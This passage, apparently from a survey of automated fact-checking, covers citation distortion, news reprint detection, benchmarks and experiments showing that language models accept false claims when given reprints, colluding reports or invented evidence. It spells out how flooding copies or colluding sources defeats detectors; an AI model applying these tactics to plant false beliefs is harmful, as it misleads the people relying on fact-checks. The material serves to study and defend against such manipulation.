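At a dependence of 0.3, the second newspaper adds about half as much as an independent report would, and the third adds less than a fifth. More newspapers could never push the probability above 74.9%, because that is how often the officer is right. For three reports, the formula for numerical estimates gives slightly higher values, 1.9 and 1.4 instead of 1.7 and 1.3.

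A fact-checker almost never knows the dependence this precisely and has to work out who got their information from whom.

### One laboratory and 242 papers

Citations can make a single source look like hundreds. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines the claim that β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations supporting their statements about it.

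Ten of the papers reported measurements directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands in a typical sample.

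The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the difference, because the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. A reader who counted citations would have seen near-unanimous agreement, even though only one laboratory was in favour and at least three were against.

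Greenberg counted 220,553 citation paths that supported the claim and 28 that were critical of it. A path is a chain in which one paper cites another, which cites a third, and so on. Review articles created many of these paths. A single review with no new data lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. A new paper that cites two reviews of the same experiment adds several paths but no evidence. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold.

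Some of the papers also misrepresented their sources. One study had found no β-amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. Another paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come first. A checker who stopped at the most recent paper would miss both errors.

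Greenberg didn't test whether the claim is true, and a single example can't show how common the pattern is. Judging whether a citation is supportive or critical also takes interpretation, and a second investigator checked only 17% of the papers. But other researchers have since found something similar. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. It reports a "frenzy of mutual citation" among researchers who believed in the operation, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness was cited only twice.

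### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in patients without such a history, despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

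*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) traces how later articles cited the letter. By the end of March 2017, 608 articles had cited it, while 11 other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. In 439 of these articles (72%), the writers used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (81%), they didn't mention that the patients described in the letter had been in hospital.

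Doctors were increasingly prescribing opioids for chronic pain, which patients treat at home, often for months or years, but the letter contains nothing about such patients. Anyone who cites it as evidence about them must assume that what holds for a hospital stay also holds for long-term treatment. In the terms of Missci, the collection of misused studies discussed earlier, that assumption is a false premise.

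Some of the 439 citations were correct, since a writer could accurately report that addiction had been rare among these hospital patients. But even the correct ones added no evidence. A doctor who had read the statement in 50 articles had still seen the result of only one search of hospital records, so ρ was 1 for those articles.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin came on the market. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. That is plausible, but a count of citations can't show how many prescriptions they influenced. The manufacturer also misled doctors directly about the risk of addiction, and pleaded guilty to doing so in 2007.

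The theory of "pseudoaddiction" spread through the same field with even less evidence. According to this theory, patients who seem addicted may really be asking for opioids because their pain is undertreated. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed it. Only 18 added to the idea or questioned it, and none of those tested it empirically.

### Following a claim back to its origin

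These cases suggest that a checker can follow each chain of citations back to whoever collected the data, then count the separate origins. At every step, the checker also has to check whether the cited document supports the statement, or errors like those in the myositis papers will go unnoticed.

Sometimes the original source of a claim can't be found. One group of researchers mapped the citations behind claims about how many physicians die by suicide. According to a reviewer quoted in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”*, they found no single primary source. Every citation trail ended in a document that cited no source, didn't contain the claim, or was inaccessible.

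*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes automating the procedure, based on a method that Muslim scholars developed for judging reports about the Prophet Muhammad. They required each report to come with a complete chain of the people who had passed it on, and graded each person's honesty and accuracy. One weak narrator limited the grade of the whole chain, but separate chains that carried the same report could raise that grade. The scholars also examined the content itself, since a good chain can carry a false statement. In Raja's system, the "narrators" include websites, programs and AI models.

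Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. It quarantined every claim that had passed through a narrator already graded as unacceptable, as it was programmed to do. A more informative test was whether it could grade four narrators from their errors. It graded three correctly but couldn't grade the one with the highest error rate, which appeared too rarely in the data. These tests don't show how well the system would handle political or medical claims, whose chains are often incomplete.

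### Copies in the news

News articles rarely list their sources as fully as scientific papers do, so researchers look for copied text instead. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet.

Their program breaks the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. It treats two articles as near-copies if the sequences they share make up at least about 60% of all the different sequences in the pair. The team then labelled 150 of the matching pairs:

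| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Licensed material, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished from another outlet | 1 |
| False match, such as identical login pages | 27 |

Ignoring lines that recur in many articles removed most of the false matches and left the overall share of copied articles at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covers only about 28% of the full collection and lacks the matching copies of many articles. Most copy chains involved two outlets, but 165 involved 11 to 50.

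Near-copies are the most visible form of dependence, but a journalist can also rewrite a press release completely and still have no other source. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers, which found that most press articles relied wholly or mainly on news agencies or public-relations material.

### Do language models count copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues tested this with claims about people who don't exist. Each model was given one or more short reports of a claim, attributed to invented outlets, and was asked whether the claim was true. Some tests included a note that all the reports were reprints of the same wire story and therefore one source. The table shows how often four models from 2024 and 2025 accepted 80 false claims.

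| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted "true" claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had only the reports to go on. The important result is therefore the change between columns. Adding two reprints of a story raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 90% and Llama's from 6% to 71%, although the reprints contained no new information. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims with one report and only 4% with three reprints.

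Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim that appeared in one report, so repetition could hardly raise its acceptance rate. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough to be due to chance, but Pro accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording is weak evidence that reports are independent, because anyone can reword a story.

The note had no significant effect on the two smaller models. It lowered Flash's acceptance somewhat with three reprints and much more with ten, to 20%. Pro accepted no claims that came with the note, although it had accepted 64% of the claims based on a single report. If it had just counted the reprints as one source, its acceptance should have stayed near 64%. It apparently treated the note as a warning, and it rejected the true claims too. A false note that the reprints were independent didn't significantly raise any model's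 acceptance.

The number of outlets also affected the smaller models' judgments. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. But both models accepted fewer claims with ten reprints than with three.

The models tested were small or older, and the prompts were much simpler than real news. The models' existing knowledge partly protected them from false claims about well-known facts, but three reprints still raised phi4's acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24%.

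Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. According to Metales and colleagues, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that language models prefer information from institutions, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the "illusion of consensus".

### Removing the copies

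If a note about shared origins has no effect on a model, a system can remove the copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles. Most of the false claims appeared in an original report and ten copies. The model received either all the reports so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each copy chain the system had detected. The table shows the share of claims the model accepted.

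| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lie spread by rewritten copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lie spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lie told by two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claim | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

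The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had found those chains with the same text-matching program they were testing. Some of the improvement may also come from the models judging a claim again whenever the evidence changed, which gave a lie with many visible copies more chances to be accepted. Llama's lower acceptance of true claims shows that repetition had made it more likely to accept those as well.

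Rewritten copies need a different detector. "Inspectors found mould in bottles of the medicine" and "Mould turned up in medicine bottles during an inspection" mean the same but share no five-word sequence. The text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it linked none of the rewrites when three language models rewrote 200 articles each.

Metales and colleagues therefore also compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two articles. A rewrite usually keeps these details, while a reporter who investigates independently tends to find new ones. The program treats the later article as a copy if less than 40% of its details are new. Suppose one article about the mould mentions Millbrook, March 2024 and Anna Weber. A later article that mentions only these three has no new details, so it counts as a copy. If it also gives an inspector's name and the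 number of bottles, two of its five details are new, or 40%, so it doesn't count as a copy on this test.

This caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It was much worse at detecting normal journalistic reuse. It flagged only 17% of the pairs of articles that relied on the same agency story or press release but were written up differently, because journalists usually add details of their own.

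The test also doesn't account for what an article says about the people it names. A report that Weber confirmed the mould and a later report that she denied it could contain the same details. A system that kept only the earlier report would discard the denial, which may be the counter-evidence a fact-checker most needs.

A missed copy looks like a new source, so someone spreading a lie gains by publishing more copies. If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Misses may cluster, however. Of 20 sets of ten plain rewrites, only three had a copy that the detector missed, while independent misses at the same rate would have produced about nine such sets.

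### Collusion

Two people who agree on a lie can each write their own article, with different invented witnesses and different details, so there is no copied text to remove. In the experiment, removing copies made practically no difference to such lies. A simple rule of accepting any claim that appeared in two separate chains let through 99% of these lies. It also rejected about half of the true claims, because only one chain had reported them.

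Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond an article's text, at who owns the outlet, which agency it credits and when it published. Shared errors can also help. Two reporters who both correctly name a factory's manager may have found the name separately, but if both misspell it in the same unusual way, they probably have a common source. Neither method would expose two careful liars with no visible connection. In that case, a detector would need evidence about the claim itself, such as a laboratory test or an official record.

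### Counting each source only once

Shao and colleagues show that telling a model to count each source once, to avoid double counting, can make its answers worse, because two reports that share a source may each contain something new.

They gave four recent models 2,976 problems like the one with the press officer. Each problem had six reports, three from each of two sources, and the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely those from the same source depended on each other. From this, the researchers could calculate the exact probability a model should give. They then repeated the problems and told the models to use only the earliest report from each source.

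Suppose six reports, three from each of two sources, all agree. Each is right 65% of the time, and the starting odds are even. If the reports make their errors independently, the probability that they are correct is 98%, but a model that uses only two of them would give 78%. If the three reports from each source are copies, 78% is correct, and counting all six would be a serious mistake. At a dependence of 0.3, the correct probability is 89%, so counting all six reports and counting only two both give the wrong answer.

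The table shows how the instruction changed the average squared error of the models' answers, measured against the exact probability. A positive number means the answers got worse.

| Model | Reports with independent errors | Reports that are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.003 (within the margin of error) |

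An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Opus and Sol had solved nearly every problem exactly without the instruction, so following it could only make their answers worse or leave them no better. Haiku tended to give too much weight to agreeing reports from the same source. The instruction improved its answers when the dependence was 0.6 or more and made them worse when the dependence was 0.3 or less. Luna's answers stayed too close to the starting odds. It rarely followed the instruction exactly, but its answers still improved when the errors were independent.

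A gentler prompt told the models that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. This prompt was safer because it never made the average result noticeably worse, but it also helped Haiku much less with copies.

The results for Opus and Sol don't show that they can recognise dependent sources in real news, because the prompt told them how strong the dependence was. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 when the prompt gave the strength as numbers. A fact-checking system would usually have even less information. Shao and colleagues also cite a study of medical claims which found that a model can recognise that several papers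 come from the same trial and still give them too much credit.

Using only the earliest report also allows manipulation, since whoever publishes first decides what counts. Taking the majority view among each source's reports worked better in Shao and colleagues' calculations. When errors were independent, its average squared error was less than half that of using the earliest report.

Several AI checkers can also count as one. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them, so three models may agree on a claim because they share an error. In Kawada and Kellis's *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), twelve models more readily accepted a wrong answer when they were already inclined to make that mistake. A second model that reviews the first one's verdict may therefore approve the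 errors they share.

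## How well do complete systems do on real claims?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model at least some of the right documents. A complete system has to search for documents, read them and reach a verdict by itself, and its errors accumulate. If it finds the right evidence for 80% of claims and judges that evidence correctly 80% of the time, it will give a correct and well-founded verdict on only 64% of claims.

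### Scoring the evidence as well as the verdict

A system can also reach the right verdict without good evidence. AVeriTeC is a widely used collection of real claims checked by professional fact-checking organisations, and most of the claims are false. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, and a program that always answered "refuted" would be right on 66 of them.

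The 2024 and 2025 FEVER competitions, named after the collection mentioned earlier, used AVeriTeC claims. A system receives a claim, searches web pages, usually among those the organisers have collected, and presents its evidence as questions and answers. It then chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a correct verdict counts only if the score for its evidence passes a set threshold. The organisers calculate that score by comparing the evidence with what human annotators found. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims that meet both requirements.

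In 2024 the winning system scored 0.61 on the original 1,000 test claims and 0.64 on 1,215 additional ones, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). In 2025 the winner scored only 0.33, but the organisers had changed both the rules and the scoring, so the drop doesn't show that systems got worse. Teams could now use only openly available models that ran on a single graphics processor and took no more than a minute per claim on average. A language model judged the evidence, replacing a method that mostly compared wording.

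*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the winning system and reprints the results under both the old and new scoring methods. The organisers' baseline tied for last place under the new method, with 0.20, but would have come first under the old one, with 0.50. The winner would have come fifth of seven under the old method, with 0.41. The old method also had a known flaw that let teams raise their scores by submitting duplicate evidence.

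A system that scores 0.33 may have gotten more than a third of its verdicts right. Some correct verdicts presumably didn't count because they came with weak evidence, or with good evidence that the annotators hadn't found.

The winning system was simple. It retrieved ten passages, added the text around each one, and gave up to 33 pages to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, in a single prompt. Ullrich and Drchal mainly credit these long extracts for its success, because the baseline worked with single sentences. When they gave the same retrieved text to older and mostly larger models, the scores hardly changed (0.42 for Qwen3, 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama 3.1).

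The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with an image, such as a photograph with a caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that the winner scored 0.55 and the baseline 0.11. Because the task changed again, these scores don't measure progress on written claims.

CheckThat!, another yearly competition, tests the steps separately. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks. In one, a system reads a post that mentions a study without linking to it, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", and has to find the paper. In another, it ranks lines of reasoning about a claim that involves numbers or dates, then gives a verdict. In the third, it receives a claim, the correct verdict and the evidence, and has to write a fact-checking article whose citations support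 the text.

The first task is especially useful for checking claims that misrepresent their sources, because people often name a study without linking to it. But a team could do well in all three tasks without building a complete system, since each task provides what an earlier step should have found. The organisers report that articles written by language models have so far been considerably worse than those written by experts, especially at building an argument from the evidence.

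### Claims from Community Notes

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test in which models can search the live web. It contains 15,992 claims in five languages, drawn from posts on X about politics and finance. Each post had a Community Note from 2025 that users had rated helpful. A language model turned the posts and notes into self-contained statements and labelled each one true or false according to the note. The researchers reserved the 3,578 most recent claims for testing, which makes it less likely that a model had seen them in training.

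The table shows macro-F1 scores for the three models that could search. Always answering "true" would score about 39.

| Model | Claim only | With step-by-step reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 38 | 55 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 67 | 78 |
| Grok 4.3 | 54 | 72 | 84 |

Every model did better with search than any of the ten did without it. Reasoning alone gave mixed results, and it lowered the scores of Gemini and both Qwen3 models tested. These are averages, and scores varied widely by language and topic. GPT-5 nano with search scored 84 on Japanese claims about finance but only 59 on French ones, of which there were only 106.

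Singh and colleagues then gave the models the links from each Community Note, in addition to ordinary search. This raised Grok's score by 2.0 points and GPT-5 nano's by 1.5, while Gemini's fell slightly. The gains are small given that people had already picked out the useful sources. The models may have found equally good pages on their own, or most of their remaining errors may come from misjudging what they read.

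Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. When the researchers judged a sample of claims independently, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels, so even a perfect checker would appear to be wrong on about one claim in ten. There is also no label for half-truths. Because a note needs approval from people with different viewpoints, the test probably contains few of the most disputed claims.

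### Why a test must hide later documents

CommunityFact doesn't fully control what a searching model can find. The prompt included each claim's date, but the search ran on the live web months later, when the Community Note and any fact-checks were already online. Some of the gain from search may therefore come from evidence published after the claim.

A test should show how well a system would have judged a claim on the day someone posted it, before any fact-check existed. Documents published later can reveal the answer even if they don't mention the claim, as the laboratory result would in the Millbrook example.

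Deleting the later documents can change the correct label for a claim. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore give a claim different labels at different times. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. For each event, they gathered the evidence available by three days before the headline date, by the day itself, and by three days after. Human reviewers decided whether the evidence at each point was enough to call the claim real or fake. If it wasn't, the correct answer was "ambiguous".

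The table gives macro-F1 scores for five of the 18 models.

| Model | 3 days before | On the day | 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 78 | 80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 80 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 34 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60 | 47 | 45 |

Before the event, "ambiguous" was correct for 84% of claims. Llama 3.3 got only 24% of these early verdicts right, because it kept choosing "real" or "fake" without enough evidence. Llama 3.1 did much better at this stage, and Xu and colleagues count it among the models that recognise uncertainty. But its score fell as evidence arrived, so it may answer "ambiguous" too often, even when there is enough evidence for a verdict.

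LiveFact also controls for what models have memorized. The researchers plan to add new events every month, and they made a second version of the test with invented names in place of real ones. If a model's verdict changes because of the new names alone, the model probably relied on something other than the evidence.

For copyright reasons, however, LiveFact's evidence consists only of page titles, source names and publication dates. The test therefore measures reasoning about headlines, and can't show whether a model would notice that a headline misrepresents its article.

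Dates also matter outside tests. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim about job growth in the 2000s that a system wrongly rejected after retrieving figures from 2024, which were accurate but covered the wrong period. A deployed system should therefore use evidence about the period in the claim. It should also use the latest documents about that period, which test designers have to hide.

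### When the evidence misleads

The job-growth example comes from RAGuard, a dataset for testing what happens when a search returns poor documents. Zeng and colleagues took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that PolitiFact had rated, reduced the ratings to true and false, and collected 16,331 related documents from Reddit. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, judged each claim with no documents, with the five documents a search ranked highest, or with a single misleading document. Zeng and colleagues warned the models in the prompt that documents might be irrelevant or wrong.

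| Model | No documents | Five retrieved documents | One misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 69% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 66% | 46% |
| Mistral (7B) | 64% | 59% | 28% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 63% | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 31% |

Part of the large drop in the last column is built into the test. The researchers labelled a document "misleading" if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it. This selects documents that fool language models, but also claims that models get wrong for other reasons. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and it shows losses of between 1 and 6 percentage points.

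Even so, those losses contrast with CommunityFact, where search raised every model's score by at least ten points. The two studies differ in their models, claims and scoring, and also in the documents they retrieve. Retrieval helps only if the documents contain better information than the model already has. A search of the open web can turn up official records and news reports, while RAGuard's documents all came from Reddit.

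The evidence can also be invented. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims on eight subjects, each with made-up supporting evidence. Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without that evidence. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.2 to 2.9 for the most obvious falsehoods and from 1.9 to 3.9 for the subtlest. Across all models, belief rose by an average of 93%, though percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

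It isn't clear how much of this is a mistake. Experts found 89.5% of the invented evidence credible, and a person who reads several plausible reports of an event should usually become more confident that it happened. A checker needs a way to find out whether the reports are genuine, but the models in this experiment couldn't look anything up, so they had only the invented evidence and their training to go on. Kekatos and colleagues note in their survey that planted evidence can mislead fact-checking systems in real use.

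### The article that *Le Point* never published

The free version of Anthropic's Claude, with web access, made this kind of mistake in April 2026, when Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested it in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*. One false claim they tested was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France, then deserted and stayed there illegally. Claude confirmed that the report existed, citing an article from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of nearly 300 websites. *Le Point* had published no such report, and the claim came from a fake video with the magazine's logo.

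The simplest check, searching *Le Point*'s own website for the report, would have caught this, but Claude apparently didn't do it. Finding nothing wouldn't fully prove that the report never existed, but it would have been a good reason not to confirm that it did. Counting other websites that repeat the claim wouldn't have helped, because none of them can show what *Le Point* published.

Another of Claude's answers misrepresented a real source. It repeated a false claim that 450 Ukrainians die each month while crossing the Tisza river to avoid military service, and linked to a 2024 article by the Russian state outlet RT. The article gave a figure of 45 deaths, which was not a monthly figure. To catch this error, Claude or its user would have had to open the link and compare the numbers.

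The audit shows that such mistakes happen, but it is too small to show how often. Claude repeated Russian falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to prompts that imitated ordinary users, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The authors work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and drew the claims from its proprietary database. NewsGuard calls the result a sharp deterioration since its earlier audits, in which Claude had always ranked first among the chatbots tested. Anthropic asked about the method but had not answered NewsGuard's questions by publication.

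### Most citations are honest

All these tests contain a far higher share of false claims than a system would meet in ordinary use. This makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice.

Suppose a checker correctly classifies 95% of bad citations and 95% of good ones, and it examines 10,000 citations. The table shows the results if 10% of the citations are bad and if 1% are.

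| | 10% are bad | 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bad citations flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Good citations flagged by mistake | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 68% | 16% |

The checker is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has so many good citations that even a small error rate produces five times as many false alarms as correct alarms. In general, if a is the checker's accuracy and b is the share of citations that are bad, the share of alarms that are correct is ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

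When bad citations are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few bad citations. If the checker flagged only 1% of good citations instead of 5%, the share of its alarms that were correct would rise from 16% to 49%. If it caught every bad citation but still flagged 5% of good ones, that share would rise only to 17%.

This also affects Verma's stricter prompt for legal citations, which caught more wrong pages but raised more false alarms. If 10% of citations in court opinions had the wrong page, the stricter prompt would lower the share of GPT-5's alarms that were correct from 34% to 31%. It could still suit a court that wants to miss as few wrong pages as possible and has staff to review every alarm.

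A result of "no problem found" is much more reliable. In the second case, the checker passes 9,410 citations, of which only five are bad. It could therefore reduce the number an editor has to review from 10,000 to 590, as long as the editor checks those 590 rather than assuming they are errors.

Complete systems that judge truth have the same problem. *Beyond Detection*, a 2026 paper by Han, Ma and colleagues, describes one in which AI agents search Wikipedia, debate a claim and vote on it. On 448 claims that Snopes had checked in early 2025, the system was right about 203 of 252 false claims and 146 of 196 true ones. At those rates, if only 10% of claims were false, about 26% of its "false" verdicts would be right. Its overall accuracy was 78%, only about three percentage points higher than that of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that was trained on labelled examples and looked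 nothing up.

A system's wrong verdict can mislead people even when they also see a correct fact-check. Han and colleagues showed people true claims that the system had wrongly called false. Without any explanation, people judged 69% of these claims correctly. That fell to 52% with the system's explanation and rose to 83% with the Snopes article written by human fact-checkers. With both, it was 76%. Each group had only 25 people, but the same pattern appeared for false claims that the system had called true.

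### What a verdict should contain

Readers might be less likely to accept a wrong verdict if they could see what it was based on. Kekatos and colleagues object that many automated systems mainly provide a label, so a confident mistake looks the same as a correct answer. They call the missing part a *warrant*, a separate record that someone else can check. It should show which document determined the verdict and what would have changed it.

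Professional fact-checkers already work this way. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires certified organisations to describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check, and to have an open policy on corrections. An automated checker could meet similar requirements with a record like this one, for the invented post that links to the large trial and claims the cold medicine prevents colds.

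| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim as checked | Taking the medicine lowers an adult's chance of catching a cold. |
| Citation verdict | Not enough information. The linked trial didn't test prevention. |
| Deciding passage | "All participants had a cold when they joined the trial." |
| Truth verdict | Refuted by a review of the trials on prevention. |
| What would change the verdict | New, sound trials in which people who took the medicine caught fewer colds. |
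| Evidence searched | Medical journals and trial registries up to 1 December 2026. |
| History | Published on 2 December 2026. No corrections. |

The two verdicts should be on separate lines because either can change without the other. A new trial on prevention could overturn the verdict on whether the claim is true, but the linked trial would still be the wrong one to cite.

A reader can check the result in seconds by reading the deciding passage, and software can confirm that its words appear in the source. The software check is worth doing because models sometimes correct a sentence without saying so or invent a quotation, as VeriCite and the legal tests showed. It doesn't prove that the passage justifies the verdict, so a person may still have to judge that.

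Kekatos and colleagues describe a system called VeriFin that translates financial claims into formulas and tests them against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Such a proof covers only the formula, so if the program mistranslates a claim, it can produce a valid proof of a different one.

The line on the evidence searched lets readers distinguish "refuted" from "we found nothing". No system can search everything, but Kekatos and colleagues suggest that one could guarantee that it has considered every relevant document in a named set of sources up to a given date. A reader would then know that a search of English-language journals, for instance, might have missed a trial published in Japanese.

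A checker should also be able to abstain when it can't reach a reliable finding, for example because a publisher blocks access to the cited paper or because the claim could mean two things. Abstaining is different from answering "not enough information", which is a finding about the documents. The debate system in *Beyond Detection* can't abstain, because its scoring doesn't allow ties and forces every claim into "real" or "fake".

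A system that abstains on every claim makes no mistakes but is useless, so developers should report how many claims a system answers as well as how often it is right. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set the threshold for answering so that errors are likely to stay below a chosen rate. The method relies on new claims resembling the ones used to set the threshold, which is risky because people who spread disinformation keep changing their topics and methods.

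Finally, someone must be able to correct the verdict later. Fact-checking organisations do this by hand, dozens of times a year according to Kekatos and colleagues. A record of the documents behind each verdict would at least make it easier to know which verdicts to recheck. If a journal retracted one of the trials on prevention, the system could find every verdict that relied on it, recheck those claims, and show readers the old verdict and the reason for the change.
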